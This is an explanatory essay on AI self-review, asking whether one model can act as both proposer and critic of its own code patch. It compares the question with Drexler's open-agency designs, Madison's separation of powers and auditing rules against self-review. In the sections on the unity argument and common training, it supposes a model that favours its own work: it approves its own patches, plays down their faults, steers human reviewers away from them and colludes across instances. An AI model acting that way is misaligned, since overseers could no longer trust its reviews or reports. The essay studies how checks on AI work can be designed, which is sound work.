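# Whether one AI model can check itself as both proposer and critic

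## One model in two roles, and the argument that it has one interest

In AI self-review, one language model produces a piece of work and the same model, under different instructions, looks for faults in it before the system accepts it. In software development, for example, a model writes a change to a program, and a second run of that model reads the change and approves it or sends it back. The arrangement is cheap to run, and it resembles the way firms and governments divide work between people who propose and people who check. Sceptics doubt that the resemblance is very close, because when one model does both jobs, the checker may have the same blind spots as the author, and perhaps the same interest in having the work accepted.

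### How one model fills two roles

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called its weights, and a program that uses them. The program takes in text, computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Copies with the same weights are the same model, even if they run on different machines.

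An instance is one run of a model on one text, called its context, which includes the instructions and any earlier conversation. The instance has only what training left in the weights and what its context contains, with nothing from any other run unless the surrounding software passes it on. *Role Architectures* (2023), an essay by the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler, describes this as the standard way to use such models, with every conversation starting from the same fixed parameters and no direct mechanism for long-term memory.

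A role is a job in a pipeline of such runs. The proposer produces a plan, a patch or an answer; the critic looks for faults in it. Where two roles are fairly similar, Drexler notes, a different prompt for each may be enough to set them up, and the price of an extra cross-check is some computer time instead of a salary. In symbols, with θ for the weights:

patch ~ p_θ( · | the task, instructions to write)

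verdict ~ p_θ( · | the patch, instructions to review)

Everything to the right of the bar can change from one line to the next, but θ stays the same. Each output is a random draw, so two instances with identical contexts can still respond differently, and a critic that misses a fault on one run may catch it on the next. But if the weights make an oversight very probable, it will occur in most runs.

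The proposer and critic always have different instructions, but the developer decides whether they share a context. If the model reviews code in the same conversation in which it wrote it, the critic's context contains all the proposer's reasoning. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding tool Claude Code, recommends a fresh context, in which the reviewer sees only the changed lines and the criteria for judging them, so that Claude won't be biased toward code it has just written. This is a vendor's advice, not experimental evidence, but it does show that practitioners expect a shared context to bias the review.

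During training, a developer can reward the two roles differently, for example by scoring proposals on whether the tests pass and criticisms on whether they find a real fault. If both scores adjust a single set of weights, the result is still one model, which has learned to behave differently in two kinds of context. If the developer trains two copies separately, their weights drift apart and they become different models. In both cases, the critic receives no reward for reviewing a patch after training ends, and past rewards affect it only through the weights.

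### The patch

Suppose a web shop asks a coding model to repair its invoice page. The model writes a patch, a small set of code changes, that lets customers download an invoice by typing its number. The patch works and passes the shop's tests, but it is missing a line to check that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it, so anyone who types a different number can get a stranger's invoice. Before the shop merges the patch into its main code, the same model reviews it as critic.

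Flaws of this sort are common in code that otherwise works. *SecReason* (2026) ran functional and security tests on model-written programs and counted a program as insecure if it worked but failed at least one security test. On one benchmark, CWEval, between 13.2% and 35.6% of the working programs were insecure, depending on the model. For 16.7% to 66.7% of those insecure programs, again depending on the model, the model's written reasoning had included security terms.

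It is also plausible that a model would do the reviewing. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) used Claude Code to inspect scripts from three models because people without expertise who generate code with a language model will probably use one to review it too.

*Broken by Default* (2026) comes close to testing the invoice case. The researchers took 89 programs that they had proved vulnerable with Z3, an automated solver for logical formulas, and asked the model that had written each one to review it for security. The models recognised 70 of the programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. The researchers take this to mean that the models have the relevant knowledge when they review but fail to apply it when they write.

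That is a better score than a sceptic would have guessed, but it somewhat overstates the critic's ability. The request told the model to look for security problems, and every program in the set was vulnerable, so a model that reported a vulnerability every time would have scored 100%. A working reviewer also sees sound patches, and Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is fine. The experiment does show that changing the instructions can make a large difference, since the same model that left a vulnerability in the code could usually point it out.

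### Drexler's open agencies

The case for building whole AI systems out of proposers and critics is older than these coding tools. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler contrasted this approach with what he called the unitary-agent picture, in which one powerful AI forms its own goals, makes plans that nobody else can see, and carries them out. An open agency divides this work. People supply goals as prompts. Generative models turn the prompts into many competing plans, most of which the system discards. Critics compare and evaluate the remaining plans, and people choose one with the critics' help. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and schedules, while separate monitors watch the results and trigger revisions.

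This arrangement is attractive because it tolerates faults. A bad plan has to get past the critics, then the people, then the monitors, so no single proposal or evaluation carries very high stakes. The builder can therefore use models that, in the words of *Role Architectures*, "(only) usually do approximately what we want".

Drexler's argument relies heavily on diversity. He calls for diverse proposals, critics and agents, and for "diverse, independent" mechanisms of evaluation. Proposals can be varied, he suggests, by using different prompts and different random seeds, the numbers that start off the random draws. He also cautions that the architecture describes roles and relationships but leaves open which systems fill them, so large, capable models could perform any or all of the roles. *Role Architectures* goes further and assumes that a single intelligent model could help design the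 architecture and "fill all the roles". Drexler asks there why one should not still divide the work into roles, for the sake of transparency and safety.

One reason to doubt that a single model can supply the diversity is that prompts and seeds vary its output but not what it learned. Twenty patches for the invoice page, written by one model under twenty different prompts, may differ in style, structure and length. But if the weights make the ownership check easy to leave out, many of the patches will lack it, and the critic that ranks them will have the same weakness because it runs on the same weights. The extra proposals and the critic may therefore add no diversity on this point.

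Drexler's later *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which restates his disputed argument that AI systems need not collude, sharpens the difficulty. It describes diversity among actors as "different histories, adversarial objectives". Two instances of one model have the same training history. They can receive adversarial instructions, but how far an instruction gives a model its own objective is an open question. This casts doubt on using a single model in every role, the cheapest way to build an open agency system. It does not refute the open agency model itself, which permits that design but does not require it.

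### The unity argument

The doubt can be extended into a general objection to self-review, which this report calls the unity argument. The argument uses two terms from institutions. An office is a position with its powers and duties, and the holder is whoever or whatever fills it.

1. A check works only if the checker's interest opposes the proposer's.
2. Interests belong to the holder, not to the office.
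3. When one model is both proposer and critic, one holder has both offices.

Therefore a system of this kind contains no check.

If interests belong to whoever holds a role, and one model holds both roles, then the proposer and the critic share one interest. A working check needs opposing interests, and an interest does not oppose itself, so that condition is not met. Most people already accept something like this about humans. A manager who approves her own expenses under a second job title has not had them checked, and James Madison's case for separated powers likewise relies on putting different people with rival motives in different offices.

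Here, an "interest" is a model's stable tendency to bring about an outcome, beyond the cases in which someone instructed or trained the role to do so. The term implies nothing about feelings. A critic that looks for flaws because it was prompted to does not thereby show an interest in finding them. A model would have an interest in getting its own patches accepted if, without being asked or trained to, it let them through as critic, played down their faults in the release notes, and steered a human reviewer away from those faults when answering questions.

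Whether current models have interests in this sense is a factual question, and the argument depends on the answer more than it may seem to. Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models show high-level intelligence "in systems that have no inherent goals". He was writing chiefly about models trained to predict text, and he added in a note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, could create strong intrinsic preferences. If a model has no interests at all, the unity argument still reaches its conclusion, since no interest opposes any other. But the same reasoning would disqualify many other checks. An automated test that requests a stranger's invoice, and passes only if the request is refused, has no interests, yet it would catch the missing line every time. The demand for opposed interests is therefore too strong if taken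 literally. Its defender can still apply it to checks that depend on judgment, where a reviewer has some room to be lenient.

Whether there is only one holder also depends on what one counts. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) count by permissions. They measure how many participants must act together before a coding agent can bring about a given outcome, such as deleting a file outside its workspace. When another model handles approvals in OpenAI's Codex, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes need both the acting assistant and the reviewing model. In Codex's full-access mode, the assistant can do everything alone. Chen and colleagues count each reviewer as a separate participant however independent or diligent it is, and they name this as a limit of their method. By their count, the proposer and critic of the invoice patch are two holders, as long as the patch cannot be merged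 without the critic's approval. Counting sets of weights, as the unity argument does, gives one holder. Both counts are legitimate, but the permission count shows only whether the proposer can merge the patch alone, not how much the critic's approval is worth.

### The argument without interests

One can object to self-review without assuming that a model has interests. The weaker version of the argument is that a model misses its own mistakes. If it left out the ownership check as proposer, it has to detect the omission as critic using the same weights.

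This version has support from people who don't object to AI review itself. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper in favour of handing code inspection over to AI agents, concedes that when one model family both writes and reviews code, its blind spots in the two tasks may be correlated, so that the reviewer passes the same kinds of vulnerability the writer tends to produce. In April 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, built a reviewer called "Rubber Duck" to address this concern. It uses a model from a different family than the one doing the work, for instance a GPT model where the programmer has chosen Claude. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* says that a different model is less likely to share the same blind spots, biases or failure modes. The page also promises two effectively independent perspectives, which is a much stronger claim than "less likely" supports.

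The weaker version is false as an absolute claim, because the models in *Broken by Default* caught most of their own proven vulnerabilities. It could still be true that a critic misses its own model's errors more often than an equally able critic with different weights would. The 19 missed programs can't settle this by themselves, because they might have been hard for any reviewer. A test would be to give the same programs to other models of similar skill and check whether they miss the same ones.

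The two versions also predict different failures. A critic with a blind spot should raise no concern. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave plausible but wrong patches to recent Claude models, and 106 of the reviews raised no concern. In another 163, the reviewer named a specific functional concern but still passed the patch. A blind spot cannot explain those reviews. An interest in approval could, but so could an honest judgment that the fault was too small to matter. The researchers did not code which explanation applied.

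Whether a different model would be a better critic for the web shop depends on why the current one fails. If the current critic doesn't detect that the line is missing, a model with different weights may well detect it, even one equally inclined to approve. But if it detects the omission and approves the patch anyway because it tends to favour approval, a new model with the same tendency will do no better.

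## Madison's assumption that distinct persons hold distinct offices

The demand for opposed interests comes from American constitutional theory. Its best-known statement is in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays from 1787 and 1788 that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. James Madison, a leading figure at the convention that drafted it, wrote the essays on how to keep the branches of government apart. He was worried about abuse of power, not honest error, so his theory bears mainly on the version of the unity argument about interests and much less on the one about blind spots. He also claimed less about interests than the unity argument does.

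### What Madison thought a check needs

Opponents of the Constitution complained that it mixed legislative, executive and judicial powers, which they said should be separate. Madison, in *The Federalist 47* (1788), accepted this principle but thought that they had misunderstood it. He wrote that it is tyranny when all these powers accumulate "in the same hands, whether of one, a few or many". But the French theorist Montesquieu had drawn the principle from the English constitution, under which the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, so it can't have ruled out every overlap. On Madison's reading, it only forbids the same hands from holding the whole power of two departments.

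These "hands" can belong to more than one person. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison quotes Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, who complained that all the powers of government there ended up with the legislature. Jefferson didn't think the legislature's having many members made this any better, since "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". An assembly that acts as one body is one holder, however many people sit in it. By the same reasoning, running twenty critics from one model doesn't by itself give a web shop twenty holders.

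Jefferson's complaint also shows that distinct persons are not enough. Virginia's constitution forbade anyone except county justices to exercise the powers of more than one department at the same time. But judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some also depended on it to keep their posts. According to Jefferson, the legislature had decided matters that belonged to the courts and was getting into the habit of directing the executive. Pennsylvania's legislature had varied judges' salaries even though the state constitution required them to be fixed. Madison called such written limits "parchment barriers" and concluded that they did not provide enough protection.

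Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), proposed to arrange the government so that its parts would keep one another in their places. His account contains five conditions:

1. Each department has a will of its own.
2. The members of each department have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others.
3. They depend as little as possible on the other departments for their pay.
4. They have the constitutional means to resist encroachment, such as a veto.
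5. They have personal motives to use those means.

The rule about appointments follows from the demand for a separate will. Under a strict application, the people would have chosen the members of all three departments, through channels that had no communication with one another. Madison made an exception for judges because they need special qualifications, which the method of choosing them should secure, and because their permanent tenure "must soon destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever appointed them. His concern was therefore the continuing dependence that appointment creates, and he could accept one department choosing another's members if something else ended that dependence.

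Madison does not list distinct persons among his conditions, but the personal motives he relies on would not work without them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote, and to achieve this he wanted to connect the interest of the man with the constitutional rights of his place. Suppose Congress tries to take over a decision that belongs to the president. The president wants to keep his power and has a veto, so he resists without anyone having to appeal to his sense of duty. The office gives him the veto and the power he could lose, but the wish to keep that power is his own. If one man were both president and the whole of Congress, he would lose nothing when a decision moved from one of his offices to the other, so he would have no reason to resist.

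This account doesn't quite fit the unity argument's second premise, that interests belong to the holder and not to the office. For Madison, an interest of the relevant kind arises when a particular person holds a particular office. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?*, a blog essay on the same theory, gives the example of Joe Biden, who unsurprisingly sees things differently as president than he did as a senator because the presidency has different obligations. One person can therefore have different interests in different jobs. But Biden held these offices one after the other, so his case doesn't show that someone who holds two offices at once will use one to restrain himself in the other.

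Madison gives even less support to the first premise, that a check works only if the checker's interest opposes the proposer's. He describes rival interests as making up for "the defect of better motives", and says that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Rivalry is thus his substitute for good motives where nobody can rely on them. He doesn't claim that an honest and competent reviewer needs a rival interest to be useful. Auditing starts from the different rule that people may not review their own work, and it doesn't require the reviewer to be anyone's rival.

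### One person in two offices

The Constitution has only one rule against a person holding offices in different departments. The Incompatibility Clause, in Article I, bars anyone who holds a federal office from being a member of either house of Congress at the same time. A senator who becomes secretary of state, for example, has to give up the Senate seat. The National Constitution Center considers the clause important because it keeps powerful members of Congress out of the president's cabinet.

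Calabresi and Larsen (1994) point out in *One Person, One Office* that the clause's text would allow one person to be both a judge and an executive officer, or to sit in the House and the Senate at the same time. Delegates at the convention proposed banning the first combination, but the proposals failed. The broader rule of one person, one office is a tradition that developed over the next two centuries. Calabresi and Larsen strongly support it, but they don't think it has the force of federal law.

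The clause came mainly from a worry about dependence, the subject of Madison's condition on pay, rather than from the idea that nobody can check himself. Its supporters remembered how British kings had bought members of Parliament and judges with well-paid executive posts. A member who draws a salary from the king has a reason to vote as the king wishes, even if he never has to review his own acts as an official. The clause later helped to keep the president independent of Congress, but Calabresi and Larsen call this an unintended consequence. The drafting history is therefore weak support for the unity argument. It shows that the founders wanted to stop one department from buying the members of another, and that they did not ban every double office.

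Still, there are good reasons to distrust a person who holds two offices. Madison reports that under New Jersey's constitution the governor presided over one of the two legislative branches, with a casting vote, and also sat on the supreme court of appeals. If he broke a tie in favour of a bill and later heard an appeal that depended on a mistake in it, he would remember why he voted for it and might still find those reasons convincing. He might also be embarrassed to admit the mistake in public. Even if he had forgotten the vote and didn't care about his reputation, he would still approach the question with the habits of thought that led him to overlook the mistake. In a person, memory, reputation and habits of thought always come together, but a model can have some of these without the others.

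### Two people with one allegiance

A more damaging objection to Madison applies even when different people hold the offices. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that party loyalty outweighs loyalty to the institution. When one party holds both the presidency and Congress, they wrote, Congress's interest in its own power is not enough to make it a meaningful check. According to *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, NYU Law's summary of the article, one party had controlled the government more often than not since 1832.

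Levinson and Pildes accept that ambition can counteract ambition, but dispute that the ambition attaches to the office. A senator whose career depends on the party's success may gain more from a popular president of that party than from a powerful Senate. The senator and the president are different people, with different memories and reputations, but they still want the same outcome. Pildes therefore sees little point in exhorting members of Congress to be more responsible and would rather change the rules under which they act. One of the article's proposals is to give the minority party oversight tools when a single party holds both branches, because the minority has a motive to use them.

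The legal scholar Cass Sunstein praised the article but told NYU Law that it may overstate its thesis in places. He mentioned Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried, without notable success, to protect Congress's power under a Republican president. That attempt is a weak counterexample if it failed.

Elinson (2023) gave a fuller reply in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, arguing that scholars who focus on parties instead of branches have paid too little attention to conflict within parties. His earlier essay, *Party Divisions and the Separation of Powers* (2020), gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. Republicans had promised to repeal it but repeatedly failed, even though they controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency. The most conservative members demanded complete repeal, while centrists wanted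 a replacement that would preserve their constituents' coverage.

The example shows that a common party does not guarantee agreement, but it does not show that Madison was right, because the centrists were protecting their constituents and not the powers of Congress. Conflict within a party can also weaken a check. Elinson notes that disagreements among House Democrats delayed the opening of an impeachment inquiry against Donald Trump by many months and narrowed the charges. In all his cases, the members had their own interests at stake, with different voters to satisfy, different sources of money and different jobs to hope for if they lost. The party could not remove those differences, because they came from outside it.

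In *President v. Congress* (1997), the political scientist Theodore Lowi describes the first decades of the republic, when the president had no such outside support. Members of Congress nominated the presidential candidates, and people expected the House to choose among them whenever there were three or more serious contenders. The president was a separate person in a separate office with a veto, but his political future depended on Congress, and the presidency gradually came under congressional control. Around 1830, party conventions took over the nominations and electors began to pledge themselves to a candidate in advance, which gave presidents a popular base of their own. So parties, which Levinson and Pildes blame for weakening the separation of powers, also once restored it by changing who chose the president.

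Lowi's later history illustrates the danger of too much opposition. By the 1990s each party had become used to controlling one branch. Lowi thought the branches were now as separate as the founders had wished, and that as a result the government made almost no substantial new decisions. A critic with a motive to resist has a reason to oppose good proposals as well as bad ones. If a web shop's critic blocked every patch, it would keep out the leaking invoice page but also prevent the shop from ever getting a working one.

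### The conditions applied to the invoice patch

Madison thought his policy applied to "the whole system of human affairs, private as well as public", so it is fair to try it on the office of code reviewer. In the web shop, the model that left the ownership check out of the invoice patch now has to review that patch.

**Constitutional means.** The shop can meet this condition by configuring its software so that no patch merges without the critic's approval, and by denying the proposer the credentials to change that setting. In one respect this is firmer than anything Madison had, because his limits on power needed people to enforce them, while a merge rule works automatically unless someone with the right credentials switches it off. An instruction to the critic to be independent and rigorous is much closer to a parchment barrier, because it has effect only if the model follows it. But a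 veto is useful only if its holder is willing to use it. Madison doubted that a president with an absolute veto would always exert it "with the requisite firmness", and the AI code reviewers that named a concern and still passed the patch may have had the same weakness.

The shop can let the two roles overlap somewhat. Madison allowed each department a partial role in the business of the others, and he argued in *The Federalist 48* that the separation wouldn't last without some mixture. By analogy, the critic may suggest the missing line and the proposer may answer the critic's objections, but the proposer must not be able to approve the patch.

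**Appointment.** Design can also meet this condition for day-to-day purposes. If the shop's own software starts the critic and supplies its instructions, the proposer has no say in who reviews the patch. If the proposer starts its own reviewer and writes the instructions, it does have a say, and it might ask only whether the download works. In both cases, however, the same developer trained the weights that both instances run on. Madison accepted a common source, since he wanted every department to draw its members from the people, but he wanted them to come through separate channels. Two runs of one model come through the same channel because they share the same training.

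**Independent pay.** After training, neither instance is paid for its work, so the critic cannot lose income by criticizing the proposer. Madison wanted independent salaries so that officials could act on motives they already had without risking their income. The critic meets this condition, but meeting it does not give the critic a motive. The closest thing to a salary that the proposer might control is the critic's information. A critic that reads only the proposer's summary of the patch will probably not detect that the ownership check is missing. The shop can prevent this by giving the critic the changed lines directly.

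The condition that each office have **a will of its own** is only partly met. Madison proposed to divide the legislature into branches with "different modes of election, and different principles of action", so that they would have as little connection as possible. Separate instructions give the critic different principles of action, at least on paper. But the two roles have no equivalent of different modes of election, because the same training produced both. Of the changes that give neither role a motive, using a second model with different training would do the most to satisfy Madison.

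**Personal motives.** A critic that gets only a prompt does not meet this condition at all. It loses nothing if the shop merges the patch and strangers download one another's invoices, and it gains nothing if the shop blocks the patch. Its run ends with the verdict, so it has no office to defend as a president does. The shop can instruct it to search for faults, but an instruction alone gives it no interest in finding them. Developers could try to create opposition by rewarding the two roles differently during training.

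The check can still work when one model fills both roles. Madison wrote that the means of defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack", and he feared officials who wanted more power. If the proposer has no interest in getting its patch accepted, there is no ambition for the critic to counteract. The missing line is then an ordinary mistake, and the critic can catch it without a rival motive if it notices the omission and is willing to report it. The lack of distinct persons becomes a serious problem only if the model tends to push its own work through, or to approve work in general, because the critic would then have the same tendency.

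### Common appointment, common party or common person

How much the failed conditions matter depends on which human case common training resembles. It differs from common appointment because a judge has convictions before being appointed, whereas training forms whatever a model has in place of convictions, and forms it once for both roles. Madison's exception for judges would largely excuse a common appointment, since permanent tenure frees judges from their appointer and lets them act on their own convictions. A critic is just as free, because nobody can reward or punish it for its verdict, but it will still review the invoice page with the same dispositions that produced it. The comparison with appointment better fits a shop that buys two separately trained models from one company.

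A common party is a closer fit, though it probably makes the model look more divided than it is. Elinson's rebels disagreed with their own party because they had voters, donors and careers that their colleagues did not share. Two runs of one model differ only in their contexts and random draws, and a random draw can't be relied on to produce disagreement the way a faction's separate interests can. Elinson also argues that partisanship is a product of rules and procedures, which allow members to join forces or go their own way, rather than a fixed identity. Similarly, how often a critic departs from the proposer may depend on the procedure, such as whether it sees the proposer's reasons, and on the instructions, as it did for the models that caught most of their own vulnerabilities.

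The closest comparison is one person holding two offices, but a model carries less from one role to the other. New Jersey's governor would have brought his memory, his reputation and his habits of thought to the appeal. A model that reviews its own patch in a fresh context keeps only the habits of thought. It has no memory of writing the patch and no reputation at stake in the verdict, so the usual objection to judging one's own case hardly applies. It may still overlook a missing line for the same reason it left the line out.

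The comparison is less reassuring if the model has an interest in the working sense, such as a stable tendency to get code like its own accepted. The forgetful programmer would then approve the patch because it looked right to her, without knowing that she wrote it. Two instances with this tendency could act together without communicating or remembering anything, since each would bring the tendency to its own role. A fresh context would not remove the tendency, and giving the critic a veto would not help either.

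## Auditing's rule against reviewing one's own work

Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on them for investors, lenders and others who can't examine the accounts themselves. These readers would have little reason to trust the opinion if the auditor had also produced the figures. The accounting profession therefore limits what else an auditor may do for a client. These limits fit the web shop's problem better than Madison's design does, because even an auditor who only wants to do the job properly can be a poor judge of her own work.

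The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), an independent body, sets the profession's international ethics rules. It calls the danger of reviewing one's own work the self-review threat.

### The definition and the two-part test

If an accounting firm values a company's patents and later audits the accounts that include the valuation, its audit team has to decide whether the firm's own figure is right. IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) defines the self-review threat, in paragraph 600.13 A1, as the threat that a firm "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment made" or of work done when it provided another service to the client. The definition covers results that the audit team will rely on in making its own judgment.

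Before a firm accepts such work, it has to apply a test, set out in paragraph R600.14. There might be a self-review threat if there is a risk that both of these things will happen:

1. What the service produces will enter or affect the client's accounting records, its controls over financial reporting, or the financial statements that the firm is going to audit.
2. During the audit, the team will evaluate or rely on judgments that the firm made, or work that it did, while providing the service.

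The patent valuation meets both parts of the test. Writing a job description for the client's new receptionist would normally meet neither. The threshold is low because the firm only needs to find a risk, and the ethics code's use of "might" doesn't imply any particular likelihood. Motive is not part of the test, so a firm that valued the patents for free and had no wish to defend its figure would still have a self-review threat.

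Under this rule, an auditor's "own work" includes earlier judgments by anyone in the firm or in a network firm, meaning a separate firm that belongs to the same network, as the national partnerships of the large accounting brands do. If a valuer in the Madrid office sets the figure and an auditor in the Oslo office checks it, the network is reviewing its own work, even if the two have never met. Giving the audit to a different employee therefore does not remove the threat, although it may reduce it for some clients.

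These rules have changed little since 2021. IESBA's *Now Available* (2025) announced a new edition of the handbook in October 2025, and ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the rulebook of a large professional body, reproduces it. The main changes from the 2024 edition concern tax planning, outside experts and sustainability reporting. The new edition's general definition of the self-review threat covers all kinds of accountants and expressly includes their own judgments as well as those of colleagues. The numbers of the general rules on services to audit clients seem to have gone up by one, since the part on corporate finance now refers to them as R600.15 and R600.17.

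### Why self-review differs from the other threats

IESBA's ethics code lists four more threats, and the firm that valued the patents could face any of them. A self-interest threat arises if the firm goes easy on the client to keep its valuation fees. An advocacy threat arises if the firm has promoted the client's position, for example by arguing in court that the patents are worth what the client claims. A familiarity threat comes from a long or close relationship, which can make an auditor too accepting of the client's work. An intimidation threat arises if the client's finance director threatens to replace the firm unless it approves the figure.

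In all four, money, loyalty or pressure can sway the auditor's judgment. Self-review depends only on who made the earlier judgment. The threats can occur together, according to ACCA's rulebook, and the well-paid valuation creates both self-interest and self-review. If the audit then misses an inflated figure, the failure alone doesn't show whether the firm was protecting its fees or had made the same mistake twice.

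Auditing has never eliminated self-interest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of the profession's difficulties to companies hiring, paying and even firing their own auditors, who ostensibly represent other people. This arrangement fails Madison's condition on independent pay. A model that reviews its own patch has no fees to lose, but the self-review threat still applies.

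### When no safeguard is enough

An accountant who finds a threat above an acceptable level can eliminate the circumstances that create it, apply safeguards that reduce it, or decline the work. Some threat is acceptable as long as a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the accountant was complying with the profession's principles.

In paragraph 600.18 A3, IESBA lists three possible safeguards for most clients. The firm can use people from outside the audit team to provide the other service. It can ask someone who took no part in the service to review either the service or the audit work. Or it can get an outside authority, such as a tax office, to clear the result in advance. If none of these is sufficient, the firm has to narrow the service, give it up or end the audit.

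The rule is much stricter for public interest entities, a category that includes listed companies and banks. Under paragraph 600.15 A2 of the 2021 revision, a self-review threat at such a client cannot be eliminated, and no safeguard can reduce it to an acceptable level. R600.16 bans any service that might create such a threat in relation to the audit. Like the ethics code's other outright bans on services, this one applies however small the effect on the accounts.

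The rules on corporate finance advice, such as advice on buying another company, treat self-review more strictly than advocacy. Under ACCA's rulebook, if this advice to a public interest entity creates an advocacy threat, the risk that the auditor has taken the client's side, using people from outside the audit team might be a safeguard. If the advice might create a self-review threat, the risk that the firm will be judging its own work, the firm may not give it at all.

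The ban for public interest entities reflects a judgment about acceptable risk, not a finding that reviews by separate teams fail. IESBA's stated reason for the stricter rule is that stakeholders have heightened expectations of a firm's independence when the client is a public interest entity. A separate team is no worse at spotting a colleague's mistake in a bank's accounts than in a family company's, but the public will accept less risk with the bank. How the arrangement looks to outsiders also matters, because the profession defines independence to include appearance as well as state of mind.

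Under an exception to the ban on self-review (R600.17), auditors of public interest entities may give advice on matters that come up during the audit, for example by proposing corrections to the accounts. The firm must still deal with any threats other than self-review that the advice creates. It also may not take over a management responsibility, so the client decides whether to make the correction. Without some exception of this kind, an auditor who found an error could hardly suggest how to fix it.

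Auditing also has a check inside the firm. An engagement quality reviewer, who may belong to the same firm but not to the audit team, evaluates the team's significant judgments before the firm issues its opinion. Under the quality standard ISQM 2, a partner who led an audit must normally wait at least two years before becoming its quality reviewer. During this cooling-off period another partner takes over, and the former leader has time to grow less attached to the old judgments. The profession thus treats a colleague as separate enough for an internal review, but it treats the whole network as one when outsiders are going to rely on the audit and the firm has also done other work for the client.

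### What experiments on people have found

The rules do not establish that people are bad at reviewing their own work, or explain why they would be. An auditor who helped design a company's payment controls might later fail to notice that one is missing because she remembers intending to include it. Or she might notice and be reluctant to report her own mistake. Plumlee (1985), in *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors*, examined both effects, memory and bias, in internal auditors, who work for the organisation they audit. The distinction is similar to the one between an AI critic that misses a fault and one that detects it but favours approval.

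Church and Schneider, in *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design?*, found that auditors who had helped design a control system were able to stay objective about it, although research on decision making had suggested they would be reluctant to find fault with it. This is evidence that authorship doesn't always make a reviewer lenient. The effect may still occur in some cases, since a null result can miss a modest bias, and reporting a weakness in a system built by a colleague is less awkward than admitting to one that cost the company money.

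There is better evidence for a failure that needs no reluctance. Two proofreading experiments from 1993 tested the common belief that it is harder to find errors in one's own writing than in someone else's. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. After a break, they proofread one of three texts:

- their own essay
- another participant's essay, after first studying a version of it without errors
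- another participant's essay that they had not seen before

A typical error was "student like" in place of "student life". In the first experiment, the break lasted 20 minutes. Participants found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others, but they found more errors in other people's essays when they had studied the correct version beforehand. Knowing a text in advance therefore helped when someone else had written it, and having written the text themselves seemed to make its errors harder to find.

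The second experiment lengthened the break to two weeks. The researchers concluded from its results that writers' difficulty probably came from extreme familiarity with the text, not from any special quality of knowledge that people generate themselves. Someone who has just written a sentence knows it so well that she reads what she meant to write. If so, the problem should lessen as her memory of the text fades. The result gives some support to cooling-off periods, although a two-week break from an essay is very different from a two-year break from a client.

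These experiments are the most useful human evidence for the web shop because the participants had little to gain from overlooking a misspelled word, so self-review can go wrong even when neither opposed nor shared interests are involved. The experiments also suggest that a fresh context should help. A critic that continues the proposer's conversation is like an author rereading an essay after 20 minutes, while a critic in a fresh context remembers less of the patch than any author remembers of an essay after two weeks.

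However, the errors were slips by participants who knew how to spell "life" and could recognise the error once they attended to it. An author who believes that a wrong spelling is right will not find it, however long they wait before rereading. The proofreading results therefore support self-review in a fresh context when the model knows that the page needs an ownership check and merely failed to add one, but not when its weights make it likely to judge the page safe without one.

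It is harder to say whether selling other services to audit clients makes audits worse. *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity during the performance of non-audit services* reports two experiments on a related question, in which external and internal auditors judged how likely it was that a company's inventory had become obsolete during an acquisition. Obsolete inventory is worth less, so a high estimate would tend to favour the buyer. External auditors gave objective assessments whichever side they were consulting for, but internal auditors gave higher estimates when consulting for the buyer than for the seller.

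The null result for external auditors suggests that a consulting role doesn't always distort an auditor's judgment, though the result for internal auditors shows that it can. Neither result measures audit quality. That would require checking whether audits miss more errors when the firm also sells the client other services, which is hard to isolate because companies that buy a lot of advice may be larger or more complicated, and so harder to audit. The experiments also varied which side the auditor was on and didn't require anyone to review an earlier judgment, so they are closer to tests of the advocacy threat than of self-review. The case for banning self-review therefore rests more on caution and public trust than on measured harm.

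### The test applied to the invoice patch

The web shop case meets the first part of IESBA's test because the proposer's patch is what the critic reviews. It meets the second part because the critic has to evaluate the proposer's judgments, including the implicit one that any customer who types an invoice number may see the invoice. The critic may also rely on the proposer's work in less obvious ways. If the proposer wrote some of the tests, and the critic treats passing tests as a sign that the page is safe, the critic is relying on the proposer's judgment of what needed testing.

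The proposer and the critic create a self-review threat if they belong to the same "self". IESBA wrote the rule for accounting firms, and it is not obvious what corresponds to a firm when a model does the work. It could be the instance, the weights, the model family or the developer.

If the **instance** is the self, running the critic in a fresh context removes the threat. This is the view most favourable to self-review, and auditing rejects roughly this view when it refuses to treat a different employee as a different firm. A defender could reply that employees might want to protect their common employer's money and reputation, while a critic loses nothing when it rejects a patch. That is a fair point about loyalty to the author, which is less likely to bias a new instance than a colleague. But a new instance is more likely to repeat the author's mistake. The auditor in Oslo had a different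 education and career from the valuer in Madrid, and she may know something about patents that he doesn't, while two instances of one model have no such differences.

Treating two instances with the same weights as the same reviewer fits the purpose of the definition better. The rule is meant to catch cases where the source of a judgment also evaluates it, and the weights are a large part of the source of everything a model produces. A fresh context leaves the weights unchanged, and so would a two-year cooling-off period, whereas a partner who waits two years forgets some things and learns others.

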